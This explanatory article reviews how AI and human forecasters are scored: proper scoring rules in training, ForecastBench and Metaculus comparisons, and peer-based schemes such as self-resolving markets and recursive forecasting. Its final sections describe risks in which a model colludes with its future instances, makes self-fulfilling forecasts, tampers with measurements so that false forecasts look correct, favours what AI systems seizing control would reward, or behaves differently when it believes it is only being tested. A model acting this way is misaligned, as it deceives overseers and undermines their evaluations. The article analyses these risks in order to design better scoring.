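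This method gives each forecast a relative score by comparing it with the group's average, so the model's other attempts serve as the peers. The average includes the forecast being scored, which shrinks the incentive by one eighth but leaves the best report unchanged. Common versions of this training method also divide by the spread of rewards in the group. Turtel and colleagues left that step out because it would make the size of a reward depend on the other forecasts in the group and could distort the incentive to be honest.

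Besides the Brier and logarithmic scores, they tried three others:

- The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²).
- Beta(2,8) puts most weight on errors at low probabilities.
- Beta(8,8) puts most weight on errors near 50%.

All five rules are strictly proper, but they penalise mistakes differently. Suppose an event has a 5% chance. The Brier score penalises a forecast of 15% about six times as heavily as a forecast of 1%, while the logarithmic score penalises the two almost equally. A model in training makes many such errors before it approaches an honest forecast, if it ever does, so the choice of rule affects which errors training removes first.

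The table shows the results on 965 other questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. The AUC here compares events that happened with events that didn't.

| Reward used in training | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
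| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Training with any of the five rewards improved on the original model, and four of them led to nearly the same Brier loss. Beta(8,8) did worst on both Brier loss and calibration, perhaps because most of the events were unlikely and the rule gives nearly the same score to different low forecasts.

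A statistical breakdown of the errors suggests that models with similar scores had improved in different ways. Training with the Brier score mainly helped the model use relevant information, while training with the logarithmic score reduced random variation between forecasts the most. Turtel and colleagues suggest that a model with little systematic bias but more noise may suit an operator who averages many forecasts, while a steadier model may suit one who acts on a single forecast. Better use of information may matter most to an operator who ranks events or sets priorities.

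They ran the full comparison only once, and response length varied as much as sevenfold between the trained models, so the models also used different amounts of compute. When they repeated the Brier and logarithmic runs with three random starting points, the small differences in accuracy changed from run to run, but the contrast between better information and less noise remained.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

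By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still had a modest lead over the best model, GPT-4.5.

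In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that superforecasters no longer led AI systems. The top AI system, from Cassi AI, uses several models to search for evidence, forecast and combine the results. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which depend more on judgement about one-off events.

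The institute noted that the results fit parity better than superiority, and that its human forecasts dated from 2024, so it had to adjust statistically for the time gap. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, made this gap its main objection in *Not So Fast*. It also pointed out that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although teams forecast better than individuals. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

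To avoid relying on old human forecasts, Metaculus has ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the AI systems each season. It compares the professionals as a team with a team of the ten best AI systems, which it chooses by their results on other questions. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the AI team's probability for the actual outcome to the professional team's, so a negative score means the professionals did better.

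| Season | AI team against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, −20 means the AI team gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did, and −0.26 means about 0.3% lower. The summer gap is far from statistically significant, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, published 1 December 2026). Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. A larger team of all 274 AI systems did worse, scoring −12.08.

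AI systems have done well against humans in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places in August. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in The Straits Times, reported that two AI systems finished first and second in early September.

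These results may not extend to conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. A test about a year earlier had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts interviewed for *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 blog post from Astral Codex Ten, thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters on these questions.

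### Copying the market

ForecastBench includes with each market question the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due, so a high score need not reflect independent judgement. Good Judgment noted that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment also described a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and reported relying heavily on market-based trackers.

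Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what copying is worth. On market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's own Brier loss from the forecaster's, which makes the result a relative score with the market as the only peer. It then converts the result to an index on which always saying 50% earns about 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. The figures for August 2026 were:

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
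|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Three quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no better than a copier would have. In a stricter test of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did beat the price in ordinary tests. Dominus considers those tests fair because others had singled out the system and the superforecasters before the analysis.

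The copying problem therefore affects the scores of most entries more than it affects the parity result. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% looked about right. A forecast that resembles a price isn't proof of copying, since an independent forecaster with the same evidence might reach the same figure.

Dominus found another flaw that makes the index hard to compare over time. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that the superforecasters led the nearest AI system 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August, the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although their two-year-old forecasts had not changed. The conversion depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions, which had risen as new ones resolved.

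Tao and colleagues' benchmark is a cleaner test because it removes any mention of the market's own price from the saved search results that models see. The questions come from two prediction markets. On 144 questions from September 2026, the market's last price before the forecast deadline had a Brier loss of 0.176. Four general-purpose models scored between 0.217 and 0.244, and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.208. These models were not specialised forecasting systems like Cassi's, and they could not run their own searches.

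The models almost matched the market on ordinary sports bets, and nearly all of the gap came from other subjects. Where the models trailed badly, missing public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misread evidence. For one new album, every search service returned first-week sales projections of at most 46,000 copies. The market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000.

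## Forecasts that resolve late or never

A forecast of how many people pandemics will kill over the next century resolves too late for its outcome to be used as the basis for a reward. An estimate of how many deaths a mask mandate would have prevented in a country that never adopted one has no outcome to check it against. To score such forecasts, an operator needs a substitute for the outcome, such as a later forecast or a separate team's forecasts. If the outcome will arrive within months, a chain of shorter forecasts can link today's forecast to it.

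### A later forecast as the answer key

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use the last forecast in a sequence in place of the outcome.

1. Agents arrive one at a time. Each has some private evidence, sees all the earlier forecasts and states a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability.
3. The last agent's probability, r, becomes the answer key.
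4. The last k agents receive a flat fee. Every earlier agent receives the payment below, where q is the agent's forecast and q₀ is the one just before it.

r × ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

An agent's payment is its expected improvement in logarithmic score over the previous forecast, calculated as if the last agent's probability were right. An agent who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the last agent's probability is 80% and loses 0.17 if it is 40%.

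The last agent doesn't know the truth, but has seen every earlier forecast and so has more information than any earlier agent. Suppose an agent believes an event has a 70% chance and expects a new study to move later forecasts to either 85% or 55%, with both equally likely. These average to 70%, the agent's current belief. The same holds for any evidence still to come, because an agent who expected later forecasts to be higher on average should already have raised their own. An honest agent's best prediction of the last forecast is therefore their current belief about the event.

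### Misleading the agents who come later

The argument fails if an agent can change the last forecast by lying. In an example from the paper, the market stands at 50%. The first agent's evidence usually lowers the probability to 49% but occasionally raises it to 99%. The second and last agent has almost no evidence. If the evidence points to 49% and the first agent reports that, it earns almost zero. If it reports 99% instead, the last agent believes it and also reports about 99%. The first agent then earns 0.64, because the score pays more for confident agreement than for uncertain agreement.

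Later agents with evidence of their own make the lie less profitable. Suppose each of them has an independent clue that is right 70% of the time:

| Later agents | Average last forecast after the lie | Liar's average payment |
|---|---|---|
| One, with almost no evidence | 99% | 0.64 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.39 |
| 10 | 82% | −0.16 |
| 20 | 63% | −1.00 |

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a strict equilibrium if enough agents separate each paid forecaster from the last forecaster. Their formula gives a sufficient number, the k in the fourth step. If all agents' clues are right 70% of the time, the formula gives six. In the example with the rare 99% evidence, it gives more than 200. Ten are enough to make that lie unprofitable, but the formula has to cover the worst case.

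The proof assumes that:

- agents reason correctly, care only about their average payment and share a common prior
- different evidence always leads to different forecasts, so later agents can work out what an earlier one knew
- the agents' evidence is independent given the outcome
- every agent's evidence is worth something, but none of it is close to conclusive.

Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the known honesty guarantees for ordinary prediction markets also require agents to have independent evidence. But an ordinary market eventually pays according to the outcome of the event. In a self-resolving market, the last forecast determines the payments. If every agent has misread the same report, that forecast contains the mistake too, and agents profit by moving towards it.

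Uninformative equilibria remain, but if everyone repeats one forecast, all the scored agents after the first earn zero. It also matters that all of them are scored against the same final agent. If the operator instead scored each agent against the one ten places later, to pay people sooner, agents could alternate between forecasts of 0% and 100%. Each would reverse the previous forecast and match the one ten places later, and their payments would have no upper limit.

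Lehmann describes two human experiments with earlier self-resolving markets. In one, by Ahlstrom-Vij, people estimated the share of black balls in an urn, and the self-resolving market was as accurate as an ordinary one. But few participants passed the comprehension check, so many may not have known the markets differed. In the other, Slamka and colleagues compared three designs with an ordinary market among 78 people. All three were slightly less accurate, and none beat chance on yes-or-no questions.

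### Teams that predict each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed a simpler method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). An operator recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into separate teams and pays each according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

Karger and colleagues designed their method partly for questions about the effects of policies. Comparing forecasts of the death toll if a government mandates masks and if it doesn't can be misleading, even when the forecasters are honest. Governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying, so the forecast with a mandate may be higher even if mandates save lives. They instead ask what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. Nobody will observe that outcome, so ordinary scoring rules can't be used to reward forecasts of it.

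Predicting one other person is a poor substitute for predicting the truth. Suppose the common prior is 50% and each forecaster has an independent clue that is 70% accurate. A forecaster with a yes clue assigns yes a 70% probability, but a given peer has only a 58% chance of also having a yes clue. The peer's forecast will therefore average 53%, so that is the best report. Replacing the peer with a team that pools ten such clues raises the best report to 65%. The teams therefore need to be large and to discuss their evidence.

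Larger teams also help when only one forecaster has a piece of information. Karger and colleagues imagine someone who has read an untranslated article and thinks each member of the other team has a 10% chance of finding it. If that team has fifty members, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. But a member who finds it must also persuade enough teammates to move the team's median, and a forecaster still earns nothing for information that nobody else will find.

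Low effort is another risk. Suppose three forecasters win a prize if they all give the same number for pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all answer zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and each is an equilibrium. If one forecaster always does the modelling, and the other two know this and expect careful work to lead to the same answer, only the last equilibrium remains.

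### How reciprocal scoring performed

In their first study, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants ten questions that would resolve within a month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on the Brier score. A second competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third knew that nobody would score its forecasts. The table gives the median error relative to the third group's average, in standard deviations, so more negative values are better.

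| Group | Error of the central estimate | Error over the full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Both scored groups did better than the unscored one. Scoring against outcomes had a statistically significant advantage over reciprocal scoring only on the full range of estimates. The two groups spent about the same time on the survey and consulted similar numbers of sources.

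Lehmann points out that this study did not test two groups of equals predicting each other. Participants may have assumed that the superforecasters knew much more than they did, so the best way to predict them was to look for the truth. The superforecasters themselves competed on accuracy against real outcomes, so the truth still indirectly determined the score.

The second study came closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how 13 policies would change the number of American COVID-19 deaths. The teams did not communicate, yet their rankings for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Both ranked a combination of a mask mandate, mask distribution and a three-week stay-at-home order first, and the forecasters' combined estimate was that it would save more than 40,000 lives. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the small effect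 of banning large gatherings, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders.

The teams also forecast total deaths without any new policy, a figure that later became known. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but the country had reported almost 317,000 deaths by the end of September. These errors show that careful forecasters can do well under reciprocal scoring and still be far from the truth, though they don't show that the ranking of policies was wrong. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs.

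*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes the same method for long-range scenarios. It also proposes scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgements of which questions are informative, which explanations are insightful and which measures would most reduce a risk.

### Correcting for a peer's errors

Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, accept that a peer will often be wrong and adjust the score to compensate. The operator needs two error rates. The miss rate m is how often the peer says no when the event happens, and the false-alarm rate f is how often the peer says yes when it doesn't. Let S₁ be the score a forecast would receive if the event happened and S₀ the score if it didn't. The surrogate score is

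- [(1 − f) × S₁ − m × S₀] / (1 − m − f) if the peer says yes
- [(1 − m) × S₀ − f × S₁] / (1 − m − f) if the peer says no.

Suppose m is 20%, f is 10% and the forecast is 70%. The Brier loss would be 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it didn't. The surrogate loss is −0.024 when the peer says yes and 0.547 when the peer says no. If the event happens, the peer says yes 80% of the time and the surrogate loss averages 0.09. If it doesn't, the peer says yes 10% of the time and the average is 0.49. The forecaster therefore expects the same score as if the operator knew the truth. Without the correction, someone who believed 70% would do best by reporting 59%, the chance that the peer says yes.

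Liu and colleagues estimate the error rates from the forecasters' own reports. They turn each probability into a yes or no by a random draw, then count how often one, two and three peers say yes to the same question. Suppose events happen 30% of the time and the error rates are as above. One peer says yes to 31% of questions, two given peers both say yes to 19.9%, and three all say yes to 15.4%. These figures give three equations for the three unknowns, which are the two error rates and the share of events that happen. The equations have two solutions, the correct one and its mirror image with yes and no exchanged. To choose between them, the operator has to know whether more or fewer than half of the events happen.

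With enough questions and forecasters, honesty becomes the best strategy whatever the others do, and strictly the best if their average forecast is informative. The theory assumes that the questions are alike and that forecasters' errors are independent given the truth. If all the peers copy one source, the three frequencies are equal and the equations give error rates of zero, however often the source is wrong. Language models that share misconceptions would cause a milder version of this problem. Inaccurate peers also make the score noisy. With both error rates at 45%, the difference between the scores for a yes and a no is ten times as large as with a true answer key.

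Liu and colleagues tested surrogate scores on 14 sets of human forecasts with known outcomes. With the Brier score, the correlation between forecasters' surrogate scores and their true scores was above 0.8 on nine sets. None of four other peer-prediction methods reached this level on more than six sets.

### Objections and replies

Lehmann dismisses such tests as evidence about incentives, because forecasters might have answered differently if they had expected to be scored against one another's forecasts instead of real outcomes. The results still usefully show that a surrogate score can measure the accuracy of forecasts that people made for other reasons. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock, whose study Lehmann also reviews, scored resolved forecasts against outcomes and open ones against other people's forecasts. The combined scores predicted forecasters' eventual accuracy better than their record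 on resolved questions alone, though the advantage shrank as more questions resolved.

A second complaint is that reciprocal scoring should be compared with simply asking people what they think, which is the realistic alternative when a question has no outcome. Lehmann notes that simply asking mostly works well. In the first study by Karger and colleagues, the reciprocal group beat an unscored group, which partly answers the complaint. Lehmann also cites an experiment on rare events in which scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did.

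Because such rules are hard to explain, many experiments simply tell people that honest answers will earn the most. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and finds that it reliably makes answers more accurate. In one experiment, people with real money at stake donated 44% of their earnings. People asked only how much they would donate said 77%, but those who were also told that honest answers would earn the most said 47%. The claim is not always true, and people may stop believing it if researchers overuse it.

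Choice-matching, a method by Cvitanić and colleagues, ties payment for answers that can't be checked soon to forecasts that can. Suppose the operator wants to know what share of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100. Respondents also forecast whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. The operator groups them by their answers about 2100 and pays each partly for their own forecast of the milestone and partly for their group's forecasts. A sceptic who pretends to be an optimist joins a group whose forecasts they expect to be wrong, and so expects to be paid less. The method works only if respondents think the two questions are linked. When researchers in Warsaw paired solar panels with reforestation, only 54% of people believed that support for one went with support for the other, and 25% believed the opposite.

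None of these replies addresses the objection that forecasters can agree and still be wrong. Human forecasters can at least have a reputation, a record on earlier questions and some concern for the truth, and Karger and colleagues rely on all three.

### Forecasting one's own next forecast

If a real outcome will eventually arrive, a developer can link today's forecast to it through a series of shorter forecasts. *Recursive forecasting* (Arun, April 2026), a post on Redwood Research's blog, proposes this for models that care only about rewards they will receive soon after answering. Such a model might forecast well a month ahead, because real outcomes determined its training rewards at that range. For three-month forecasts, a grader judged its answers immediately, so it would have learned to write impressive answers.

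The post's example is a presidential election on 7 November.

1. On 7 August, the developer asks the model what it will forecast on 7 September about its own 7 October forecast.
2. On 7 September, the developer asks what it will forecast on 7 October, and scores the August answer against this one.
3. On 7 October, the developer asks who will win, and scores the September answer.
4. On 7 November, the developer scores the October answer against the result.

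Suppose the model's August, September and October forecasts give a candidate 60%, 55% and 70%, and the candidate wins. Each forecast is scored against the next one, and the last against the outcome, so the Brier losses are 0.0025, 0.0225 and 0.09. The model never waits more than a month for a score. In October its best answer is its real belief about the election. In September its best answer is the average of the forecasts it might make in October, which equals its current belief for the same reason as in the self-resolving market. The same reasoning applies to August. Unlike that market, the chain ends with a real outcome.

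Arun compares the scheme to temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning that improves an early estimate by moving it towards a later one. The update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the August forecast, V(s′) is the September forecast and α is the step size. The immediate reward r is zero because no result arrives in August, and γ, which discounts later rewards, is 1. With α at 0.1, an August forecast of 60% followed by a September forecast of 55% moves the August forecast to 59.5%. Temporal-difference learning teaches a system to predict better, whereas recursive forecasting is mainly meant to get an already capable model to say what it knows. Recursive forecasting might therefore work before any training, if the model understands how the developer will score its forecasts.

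The scheme relies on the model caring only about its next score. Suppose the September forecast was 50% and news raises the probability to 70%. An honest October forecast gives the September forecast a loss of 0.04 and has an expected loss of 0.21 itself, for a total of 0.25. An October forecast of 60% lowers the total to 0.23. A model that cared about the scores of its earlier forecasts would therefore underreact to news. Arun mentions that a model might collude with its future instances, but is unsure how serious this problem is.

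### How a bias grows along the chain

A preference that affects every forecast can accumulate along a chain of forecasts. Arun considers a model that maximizes its expected score plus a bonus, b × p, for stating a high probability p. If the model expects its next forecast to be m, its best answer under the Brier score is m + b/2, so each link in the chain adds b/2. Under the logarithmic score, the best answer satisfies p − m = b × p(1 − p). For small probabilities, each link multiplies the forecast by about 1/(1 − b).

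Suppose the true probability is 1% and, under either rule, the bias raises the forecast nearest the outcome to about 1.2%.

| Links between forecast and outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 8.4% |

The growth under the logarithmic score slows as the forecast approaches 100%. Both rules are proper, but that guarantees honesty only for a model whose only objective is its score. Limited ability does less damage than bias because it affects the chain only once.

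Arun expects training to remove such biases, since each link produces an error that the developer can observe. A longer chain lets the bias grow larger but also gives training more chances to correct it. But small errors can be hard to detect. If news typically moves forecasts by 10 points a month, a bias of 2 points per link reaches twice its standard error only after about 100 independent forecasts.

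### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can help bring about the predicted outcome. Arun imagines several AI companies asking a model whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules. The model predicts that most will speed up. Each company then decides waiting is too risky and speeds up, so the forecast comes true.

A scoring rule gives the model no reason to avoid this. Suppose that publishing a 5% chance of a race would reassure the companies and make a race 5% likely, that publishing 95% would make it 95% likely, and that publishing 50% would leave it at 50%. All three forecasts are accurate. The expected Brier loss is 0.0475 for 5% or 95% and 0.25 for 50%, so either extreme forecast scores better than the middle one, and the model does equally well whether it makes a race unlikely or very likely.

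The problem affects any method of scoring public forecasts, and keeping a forecast secret until the event would make it much less useful. One proposal is to ask what would happen if the forecast were not made. Another is to build models that ignore the effect of their answers on other people's behaviour. Arun notes that both have their own problems and would need changes to work with a chain. If the model also acts in the world between forecasts, it has more ways to make its forecasts come true.

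### Measurements the model can influence

Even when a forecast doesn't affect the outcome, the outcome has to be measured. Suppose a developer asks which auditing technique will be best at detecting misaligned models, and plans to judge the techniques on models deliberately trained to misbehave. The forecaster does best by naming the technique that will catch those models, even if it would miss a model whose misalignment arose in another way. A forecaster that can interfere with the measurements could also make a false forecast appear correct, like a thief who puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the security camera.

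The risk increases if a developer uses the forecasts to train another system. If the reward is a forecast of whether the system will look safe in a later audit, training favours systems that will pass the audit, whether or not they are safe.

Forecasts about AI systems taking control are especially unreliable because the model may expect those systems to control the final reward. Its best answer would then be whatever they would reward. Arun recommends using the method for events that will resolve well before a takeover could happen, including early warning signs such as failures of AI control measures.

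### Whether the model expects to be scored

The incentive also disappears if the model thinks the conversation is only a test and its forecast will never be scored. It may then give whatever answer it expects to look good immediately. Arun therefore wants developers to build a record of keeping their commitments to models. Developers might not have to score every forecast, since a model that expects only occasional scoring may answer almost as well, just as rare checks can be enough for human respondents.

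The human experiments suggest that belief in the scoring can matter more than the formula, since the intimidation method worked on people who had never seen the formula. Copying this method is risky for developers, because an AI system that discovers one false promise has less reason to believe the next.

### Tests on language models

A search found no experiments that applied self-resolving markets, reciprocal scoring, surrogate scoring rules or recursive forecasting to language models. Arun's post reports none, and the work by Srinivasan and colleagues is purely theoretical. *Evidence Markets* (2026) presents evaluating language models as a main use for a related design, in which traders submit evidence as well as forecasts and the evidence can determine how the market resolves. It proves that traders in such a market can gain only a little by misreporting their beliefs or withholding evidence.

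The closest experiment is in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), which trained a language model on events that had not yet happened. It used prices from the 512 busiest markets on Polymarket, a prediction market, as the best available estimates of the true probabilities. The model saw each question once, with a short summary of relevant information. This worked better than training on events that had already resolved, although the questions and the information available to the model also differed. Polymarket's traders expect real events to settle their bets, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if only other forecasts settled them.
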